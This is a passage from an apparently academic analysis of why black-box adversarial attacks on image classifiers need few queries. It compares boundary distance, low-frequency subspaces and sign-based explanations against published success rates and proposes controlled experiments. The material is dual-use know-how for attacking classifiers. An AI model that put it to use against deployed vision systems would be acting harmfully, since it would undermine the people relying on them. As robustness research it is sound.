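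Malladi and colleagues explain this with the effective rank, which is the trace of a matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue. They assume some matrix of low effective rank bounds the Hessian from above throughout a neighbourhood large enough to contain the next step. With n random directions per step, the slowdown compared with true gradients is of order (effective rank)/n, rather than the d/n given by the standard analysis. This is a local version of replacing d with ED₁/L. They also assume the model has trained for many steps on a similar objective. In practice, MeZO needs a prompt that makes the new task resemble the original one.

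The evidence for low effective rank is indirect, because Malladi and colleagues judged that measuring it on a large language model would take too much computation. They found that tuning far fewer parameters didn't speed MeZO up substantially, which one would expect if the number of parameters doesn't limit its speed. They also cite measurements on other trained networks, where most Hessian eigenvalues lie near zero and a few are much larger, and they treat the number of large eigenvalues as an upper limit on the effective rank. It is an upper limit only if the remaining eigenvalues add up to almost nothing. If 100 eigenvalues are 1 and 13 billion are one millionth, the effective rank is about 13,100 (own arithmetic), yet the small eigenvalues could easily look like zero on a plot of the spectrum.

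In 2026, *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* criticized the assumption on similar grounds. The paper argues that the assumption offers "little practical guidance" for choosing a method because computing the effective rank of a language model's Hessian takes so much computation. It is also hard to check whether the effective rank stays constant as models grow.

This objection carries less weight for attacks on images, where d is far smaller and NES already makes most of the necessary queries. With one extra query for L(x), an attacker can average

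[ L(x + σu) + L(x − σu) − 2L(x) ] / σ²

over the random directions u. For small probes on a smooth loss, this average tends to the trace of the Hessian. If the loss had 999 equal eigenvalues and no others, a single direction would typically give the trace to within about 5% (own calculation). Rounded scores would make the estimate less accurate, and calculating the effective rank would also require the largest eigenvalue. Positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace, so a small value alone wouldn't establish that ED₁ is small.

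### A bound that depends on the number of outputs

*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* also offers an alternative explanation that doesn't assume low effective rank. It considers how one training step changes a network's outputs. To first order, this change depends on inner products between the gradients of the outputs at two examples, which together form a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. Measuring slopes along P random directions amounts to projecting those gradients into P dimensions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection approximately preserves the inner products, with an error that depends on P and the number of vectors but not on their dimension. For a network with V outputs, the difference between an estimated step and a true one is at most of order

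√( V log V / P )

times a factor that depends on the gradients and the learning rate.

In the paper's experiments, 50 directions per step were enough to follow ordinary training closely for language models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. As the bound predicts, the number of directions didn't have to grow with the model. But the bound is far too loose to explain why 50 were enough. These models have about 50,272 outputs, one for each token in their vocabulary, so bringing the square root down to 1 would take V log V, or about 544,000, directions (own arithmetic).

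A second experiment kept P at 50 and varied the number of outputs of a small artificial network. The relative error of the kernel rose from 0.28 with 2 outputs to 3.69 with 1,000, the number of ImageNet classes.

The same argument would apply if the step changed the image instead of the weights. Given enough random directions, a step along the estimate ĝ would change the outputs by about as much as a step along the true gradient g with the same step size η. But ĝ is about √(d/P) times as long as g, or 55 times as long for a 224 × 224 photograph and 50 directions. Shortening the step to fit the same ℓ2 budget divides the rise in the loss by 55, so the result depends on the dimension again (own derivation). The paper acknowledges that estimated and true gradients are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, and argues that the change in a model's outputs matters more than the angle. But in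 an attack with a norm budget, the angle determines how much the outputs can change.

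## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

All five explanations are compatible with a low query count, so the count alone can't show which is right. A better test is to change one condition whose effect the explanations predict differently.

| Condition changed | Explanation tested | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the budget ε | Close boundary | Four times as many queries |
| Double the distance r, through a harder target class or adversarial training | Close boundary | Four times as many queries |
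| Search a subspace that holds more of the gradient than a random one | Shared directions, low frequencies | Fewer queries |
| Search a random subspace of the same size | Shared directions, low frequencies | No saving |
| Switch from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 | Signs | Sign-based attacks lose much of their advantage |

Smoothness has no row because the first two predictions already assume a nearly linear loss.

The factor of four also applies inside a fixed subspace, so it doesn't show which directions an attack uses, but it does rule out some other ways of searching. An ℓ∞ attack that changes only some of the pixel values should need only twice as many queries when ε halves, because its query count grows as r/ε. With the same halving, an attacker who tried random directions and kept only the best one would go from 1,000 tries to about a trillion (own derivation).

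### Why averages over successes mislead

Averaging query counts over successful attacks alone over-represents images near the decision boundary, and this bias grows as the task gets harder. Suppose four images need 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 queries, and the cap is 10,000. The attack succeeds on the first three, which average 3,500 queries. If halving the perturbation budget quadruples every count, only the first two images stay under the cap, and they average 5,000. The published average then rises by only 43%, although every image needs four times as many queries.

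*GreedyPixel* (2025) describes an attack that alters pixels one after another. Raising its cap above 100,000 queries on ImageNet barely improved the results, because the extra queries went mainly to images on which the attack had already failed. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that evaluations typically report success rates and query counts but not how success varies between images.

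Reporting success rates at several query caps avoids this bias, because failed attacks still count in the denominator. If the attack succeeds on half of all images within 1,000 queries, the median is 1,000 regardless of how many queries the other images would have needed.

### Halving the budget

The best data for this test come from Reza and colleagues, who ran GSBA^K and Square Attack on three undefended ImageNet networks. They used 1,000 correctly classified images per network, three ℓ2 budgets and query limits of up to 30,000. If the factor is four, the last two columns should match.

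| Network | Attack | Success, budget 2, 5,000 queries | Success, budget 1, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | GSBA^K | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| ResNet-101 | GSBA^K | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| VGG-16 | GSBA^K | 91.0% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 75.8% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-101 | Square Attack | 71.2% | 61.8% |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 77.7% | 72.5% |

The success rates for GSBA^K match to within a percentage point on every network. When the attack has to push the correct class out of the top two, three or four predictions on ResNet-50, the largest difference is 1.2 percentage points, for the top four (55.6% and 56.8%).

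The match may be partly a coincidence. GSBA^K searches 9,408 low-frequency dimensions, and on a linear loss, queries beyond the first 20,000 would add little information. The estimate would then predict a lower success rate at the smaller budget. GSBA^K keeps improving, perhaps because it measures new gradients at each boundary point it reaches.

On ResNet-50, Square Attack needed five to six times as many queries when the perturbation budget was halved (own arithmetic). It fooled the model on half of the images within 1,000 queries at a budget of 2 and within 5,000 at a budget of 1. Reaching about 76% took 5,000 queries at the larger budget and 30,000 at the smaller one.

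The low-frequency explanation can account for the excess. Square Attack starts with large squares, which resemble smooth patterns and use the part of the gradient with the most energy per dimension. Under a tighter budget, it has to continue with smaller squares, which make less progress per query (own inference).

Transformers seem to follow the same rule. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) tests SurFree, a labels-only attack that keeps shortening its perturbation, on ViT-B/32. The median ℓ2 length fell from 9.3 at a total cost of 1,000 to 2.9 at 10,000 and 2.5 at 15,000. If length were inversely proportional to the square root of cost, it would have fallen from 9.3 to 2.9 and 2.4 (own arithmetic). Some queries cost more than others in this experiment, so total cost is proportional to the number of queries only if the mix of queries stays constant.

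### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, which is usually farther away than the nearest wrong one. The estimate predicts that the number of queries rises with the square of that distance.

Reza and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 pairs of images in which the second image supplied the target class. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, GSBA^K needed about 1,000 queries to fool the model on half of the images in untargeted attacks and about 21,700 in targeted ones. The target class would have to be about 4.7 times as far away to explain this increase (own calculation, interpolating between the published caps).

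Distance depends on the network and the image, not on the attack, so the same 4.7 ratio of targeted to untargeted distance should explain Square Attack's results. If Square Attack requires five to six times as many queries each time the distance doubles, targeted attacks should take 36 to 53 times as many as untargeted ones (own arithmetic). Its targeted success rate was 29.6% after 40,000 queries, so the measured factor is above 40. The results of the two attacks agree reasonably well, but no white-box measurement confirms the ratio.

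Halving the budget in targeted attacks gives a less consistent result. GSBA^K succeeded on 71.6% of pairs with a budget of 4 and 10,000 queries, and on 69.9% with a budget of 2 and 40,000 queries. When the query limits were halved to 5,000 and 20,000, the smaller budget did clearly better, by 47.5% to 36.3%. A fixed number of queries used to reach the boundary for the first time may explain the difference. In a separate test on 100 images, the attack needed a median of about 1,800 queries for this step. Subtracting these from the 5,000 and 20,000 leaves the smaller budget with 5.7 times as many queries, rather than four (own arithmetic).

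A second experiment by Reza and colleagues varied the target class while keeping the attack and the network fixed. They attacked 100 images on an Inception v3 network that recognizes 20 kinds of object. The target was the wrong class with the highest score, a random wrong class, or the class with the lowest score. With perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 4 and attacks limited to 10,000 queries, GSBA^K succeeded on 81%, 41% and 15% of images, respectively, and Square Attack on 79%, 32% and 10%. The distance explanation predicts this order if classes with lower scores are farther from the original image.

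Square Attack's results on this network also fit the factor of four. For the lowest-scoring class, its success rate was 27% with 10,000 queries at a budget of 8, and 28% with 40,000 queries at a budget of 4. For random classes, the rates were 52% and 58%, a small difference for a sample of 100.

We can't test this prediction by comparing the two best-known NES query counts for Inception v3, because the papers measured them differently. The targeted count in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* is a median under a cap of one million queries, with 99.2% success. The untargeted count in *Prior Convictions* is an average over successful attacks under a cap of 10,000 queries.

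### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training should make attacks harder by moving the boundary away from the image. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared an undefended ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using two attacks that rely on substitute networks and limiting perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 4/255. BASES fooled the undefended network on 81.08% of images, but the adversarially trained one on only 2.56%, even with four times its usual computation. For TREMBA, the figures were 89.56% and 5.24%.

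Doubling r would require four times as many queries, so the linear estimate can explain this collapse only if r more than doubled for most images. But the attacks may also have failed because the substitute networks' gradients no longer pointed in useful directions. The experiment can't separate these causes because adversarial training changes both the distance and the gradients' alignment.

Comparing a black-box attack with a white-box one on the same network can show whether the number of queries limits the black-box attack's success. Krone and colleagues report that RIBA, their 2026 attack, matched white-box attacks on an adversarially trained network. If so, an attacker who knew the gradients would also have failed on most of the images that RIBA failed on.

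Reza and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained networks but gave no results for undefended versions of them. With an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 5,000 queries, GSBA^K fooled an adversarially trained Inception v3 on 82% of 100 images, close to its 85.3% on an undefended ResNet-50. In targeted attacks with a budget of 8 and 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 62% of images against the Inception network and on 86% to 95% against three ResNet-50 networks trained on altered but not adversarial images. Adversarial training may have made only the targeted attacks harder, but the networks also differ in architecture and input size.

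### Aligned and random subspaces

GSBA^K already includes half of the subspace test. In attacks that had to make two chosen classes the top predictions, restricting the probes to 9,408 low-frequency dimensions raised the success rate from 47% to 72% with 4,000 queries. The other half would repeat the attack in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. If the low frequencies help because they contain more of the gradient, the success rate in the random subspace should be no higher than 47%. If it also rose to 72%, the smaller number of dimensions would be the reason.

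Godfrey and colleagues restricted a white-box attack to random subspaces. Its success rate fell substantially only when the subspace had less than about a tenth of the input dimensions, and a larger perturbation budget made up for the loss. The experiments measured how much a random subspace hinders an attacker who knows the gradient. We can still only infer from the linear estimate whether it saves queries for an attacker who doesn't.

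The comparison of low, middle, high and random frequency bands provides the missing control for white-box attacks, and the low band was the most effective. The closest black-box equivalent is the set of shape tests on Square Attack, in which squares worked better than the same number of scattered pixels.

### From ℓ∞ to ℓ2

The best ℓ2 step depends on the sizes of the derivatives as well as their signs, so attacks that ignore the sizes should lose some of their advantage under ℓ2. The savings from smooth patterns should remain, because the similarity between neighbouring derivatives doesn't depend on the norm.

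Square Attack's advantage over NES does shrink under ℓ2. On ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, NES averaged 1,397 queries and Square Attack 73, a factor of 19. Under ℓ2 the averages were 2,193 and 616, a factor of 3.6 (both factors are own arithmetic). The NES averages leave out more failed attacks, and the two ℓ2 experiments may have used different budgets. Square Attack also builds its patches differently under ℓ2, so the norm isn't the only change.

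Attacks that use the sizes of the slopes do relatively better under ℓ2. With a perturbation budget of 4 and 1,000 queries, Square Attack and GSBA^K fooled ResNet-50 almost equally often, on 75.2% and 74.9% of images. With a perturbation budget of 1 and 30,000 queries, GSBA^K succeeded on 87.9% of images and Square Attack on 76.1%. Suya and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the literature. Attacks that don't estimate gradients tend to do better under fixed budgets, especially in ℓ∞, while gradient estimation is better at finding small perturbations.

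The reduction in queries from tiling did not shrink. In *Prior Convictions*, it was a factor of 1.7 in ℓ∞ and 2.4 in ℓ2, as the spatial explanation predicts.

SignHunter would be a cleaner test of the sign explanation than Square Attack, because its blocks don't depend on a shape chosen for images. But Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's main result, a 2.5-fold reduction in queries, combines both norms and three datasets, so it can't show whether the advantage is smaller under ℓ2.

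### Larger images

Enlarging an image adds dimensions without adding detail. Simon-Gabriel and co-authors (2019) enlarged CIFAR-10 images to study how a network's vulnerability depends on input size. They found that the sum of the absolute derivatives grows roughly as √d, which would make r∞ shrink as 1/√d. In the estimate n ≈ d(r∞/ε)², the increase in d would then cancel the decrease in r∞², so NES should need about the same number of queries at every size (own derivation).

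If the network averaged the added pixels, NES's query count would instead grow in proportion to d, while an attack that changed whole blocks of pixels together would need no more queries than before. Counting queries for both kinds of attack on enlarged images would therefore separate the effect of a closer boundary from the effect of spatial structure.

The available comparisons of query counts are between different datasets. Krone and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on 9,498 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and two ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each with a budget of 0.05. They capped every attack at 10,000 queries and calculated median query counts from successful attacks only.

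| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, Inception v3 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, median | 116 | 1,021 | 690 |
| SimBA, success | 99.81% | 84.8% | 80.4% |
| Square Attack, median | 67 | 31 | 102 |
| Square Attack, success | 100% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

An Inception v3 input has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Adjusting Square Attack's CIFAR-10 median to the larger budget by the factor-of-four rule lowers it to 26 queries, close to the 31 on Inception v3. After adjustment, SimBA's median rises 14- to 22-fold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, depending on whether its query count falls as 1/ε or 1/ε² (own arithmetic). SimBA's true increase must be larger, because it failed on 15.2% of the ImageNet images.

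Spatial structure predicts this pattern. Square Attack begins with squares that cover a fixed fraction of the image, so it has about the same number of first choices at any resolution. SimBA tries perpendicular patterns one at a time, and a larger image has more of them. The comparison is still a weak test, because the datasets also differ in number of classes and the networks differ in architecture.

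### Convolutional networks and transformers

The same experiment provides the clearest comparison of architectures. ViT-B/16 takes smaller images than Inception v3 (150,528 values versus 268,203). If the distance ratios are equal, Inception v3 should need 1.8 times as many queries by the linear estimate. SimBA's median query count was 1.5 times as high on Inception v3, which suggests that the boundary is at a similar relative distance in both networks (own arithmetic).

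Square Attack's medians, by contrast, support the idea that squares work partly because they fill the windows of convolutional filters. If so, their advantage should be smaller on a transformer. By median, Square Attack was 33 times as fast as SimBA on Inception v3 and 7 times as fast on ViT-B/16. But the averages show a much smaller drop, from 7.1 times as fast to 5.7. Most of the lost advantage is therefore on easy images, where the starting stripes alone may be enough to fool Inception v3 (own inference).

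RIBA's medians differed less between the two networks, at 66 and 79. For both, it generates perturbations at 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges them, so it searches smooth patterns without relying on squares. Smoothness therefore seems to help on transformers too.

### One query count, factor by factor

If the explanations are right, their effects should multiply to give roughly the number of queries an attack uses. The calculation below predicts the median number of queries for GSBA^K on ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of 2. In Reza and colleagues' data, the true median is almost exactly 1,000 queries, since the attack had succeeded on 50.4% of all 1,000 images by that point.

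| Step | Multiplier | Slopes | Source of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | | 150,528 | exact |
| Close boundary: (r/ε)², with r = 0.34 | 0.029 | 4,386 | NES on ResNet-50 |
| Low frequencies: k/(sd), with s = 0.20 | 0.31 | 1,371 | GSBA^K with two target classes |
| Reuse of old gradients | 0.82 | 1,124 | the time prior on Inception v3 |

(All figures except d are own arithmetic.)

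GSBA^K uses about one query per slope, so the prediction is about 1,100 queries. The agreement is better than the inputs justify.

The distance r is the least certain input. It is calculated from NES's average query count and assumes that NES had the typical ℓ2 budget of 4.0. If the budget was 5.0, the boundary multiplier would be 56% larger. Using an average also overstates r for a typical image because a few hard images raise the average, although leaving out failures lowers it. If the median image takes half as many queries as the average, the multiplier halves. The only direct limit on r is much looser. GSBA^K found adversarial changes no longer than 1 on 87.9% of images, so r is at most 1 for those images. Using r = 1 would give a prediction of about 9,600.

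The captured share ranges from 0.18 to 0.25 across experiments, so its multiplier ranges from 0.35 down to 0.25. Reuse saved 18% under ℓ2 and 30% under ℓ∞, but those figures come from a different attack on a different network. GSBA^K reuses information differently, by combining each new gradient with the direction of its current boundary point, and its saving could be zero. Together, these uncertainties mean the prediction could be anywhere from about 400 to 2,400 queries, even without using the loose limit on r (own calculation).

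Because r comes from another attack's query count, the calculation mainly tests whether the two attacks are consistent. An error in the linear estimate that affected both equally would cancel out. The same method does worse on VGG-16, where it predicts about 640 queries but GSBA^K needed about 1,000, as it did on ResNet-50 (own arithmetic). VGG-16 had been much easier than ResNet-50 for NES to attack, so either NES's settings suited VGG-16 better or the low frequencies contain less of VGG-16's gradient.

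The factors also depend on one another. If an old gradient estimate is useful, making new measurements more efficient saves fewer queries. On a linear loss, restricting the attack to low frequencies also prevents it from succeeding on images with a distance ratio above about 0.45. Adversarial training can change r and s together. Multiplying the savings measured in separate experiments can therefore count the same benefit twice.

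### Comparisons that nobody seems to have run

The most informative experiment would use a white-box attack to estimate each image's distance r to the decision boundary, then plot the number of queries a black-box attack needs against r². This would avoid having to infer r from query counts. If the close-boundary explanation is right, the points should fall on a straight line through the origin, with a steeper slope for NES than for attacks that choose better directions. Any scatter around the line would show how much other differences between images affect the number of queries.

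The missing control would be to run the same black-box attack in a random subspace and in a low-frequency subspace of equal dimension. To test the effect of reusing earlier gradient estimates, *Prior Convictions* compares NES, the time prior alone, and the time prior with tiles. Adding a version with tiles alone would show how much the savings from the time prior and from tiling overlap.

ℓ∞ attacks need a test at several budgets with complete query distributions. When Moon and colleagues cut the ℓ∞ budget from 0.05 to 0.01, NES's success rate within 10,000 queries fell to 48.2%. A fivefold smaller budget should require 25 times as many queries, so NES should reach the same 48.2% within 400 queries at the original budget (own arithmetic). The published success rates at 10,000 queries can't show whether it does.

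For adversarial training, the missing experiment is to run the same attack at several budgets on two networks of the same design, one undefended and one adversarially trained. If distance explains the difference, dividing each image's budget by its own r should make the two success curves coincide. Running NES on a transformer would also show whether attacks that use no spatial structure fool it as easily as they fool a convolutional network.
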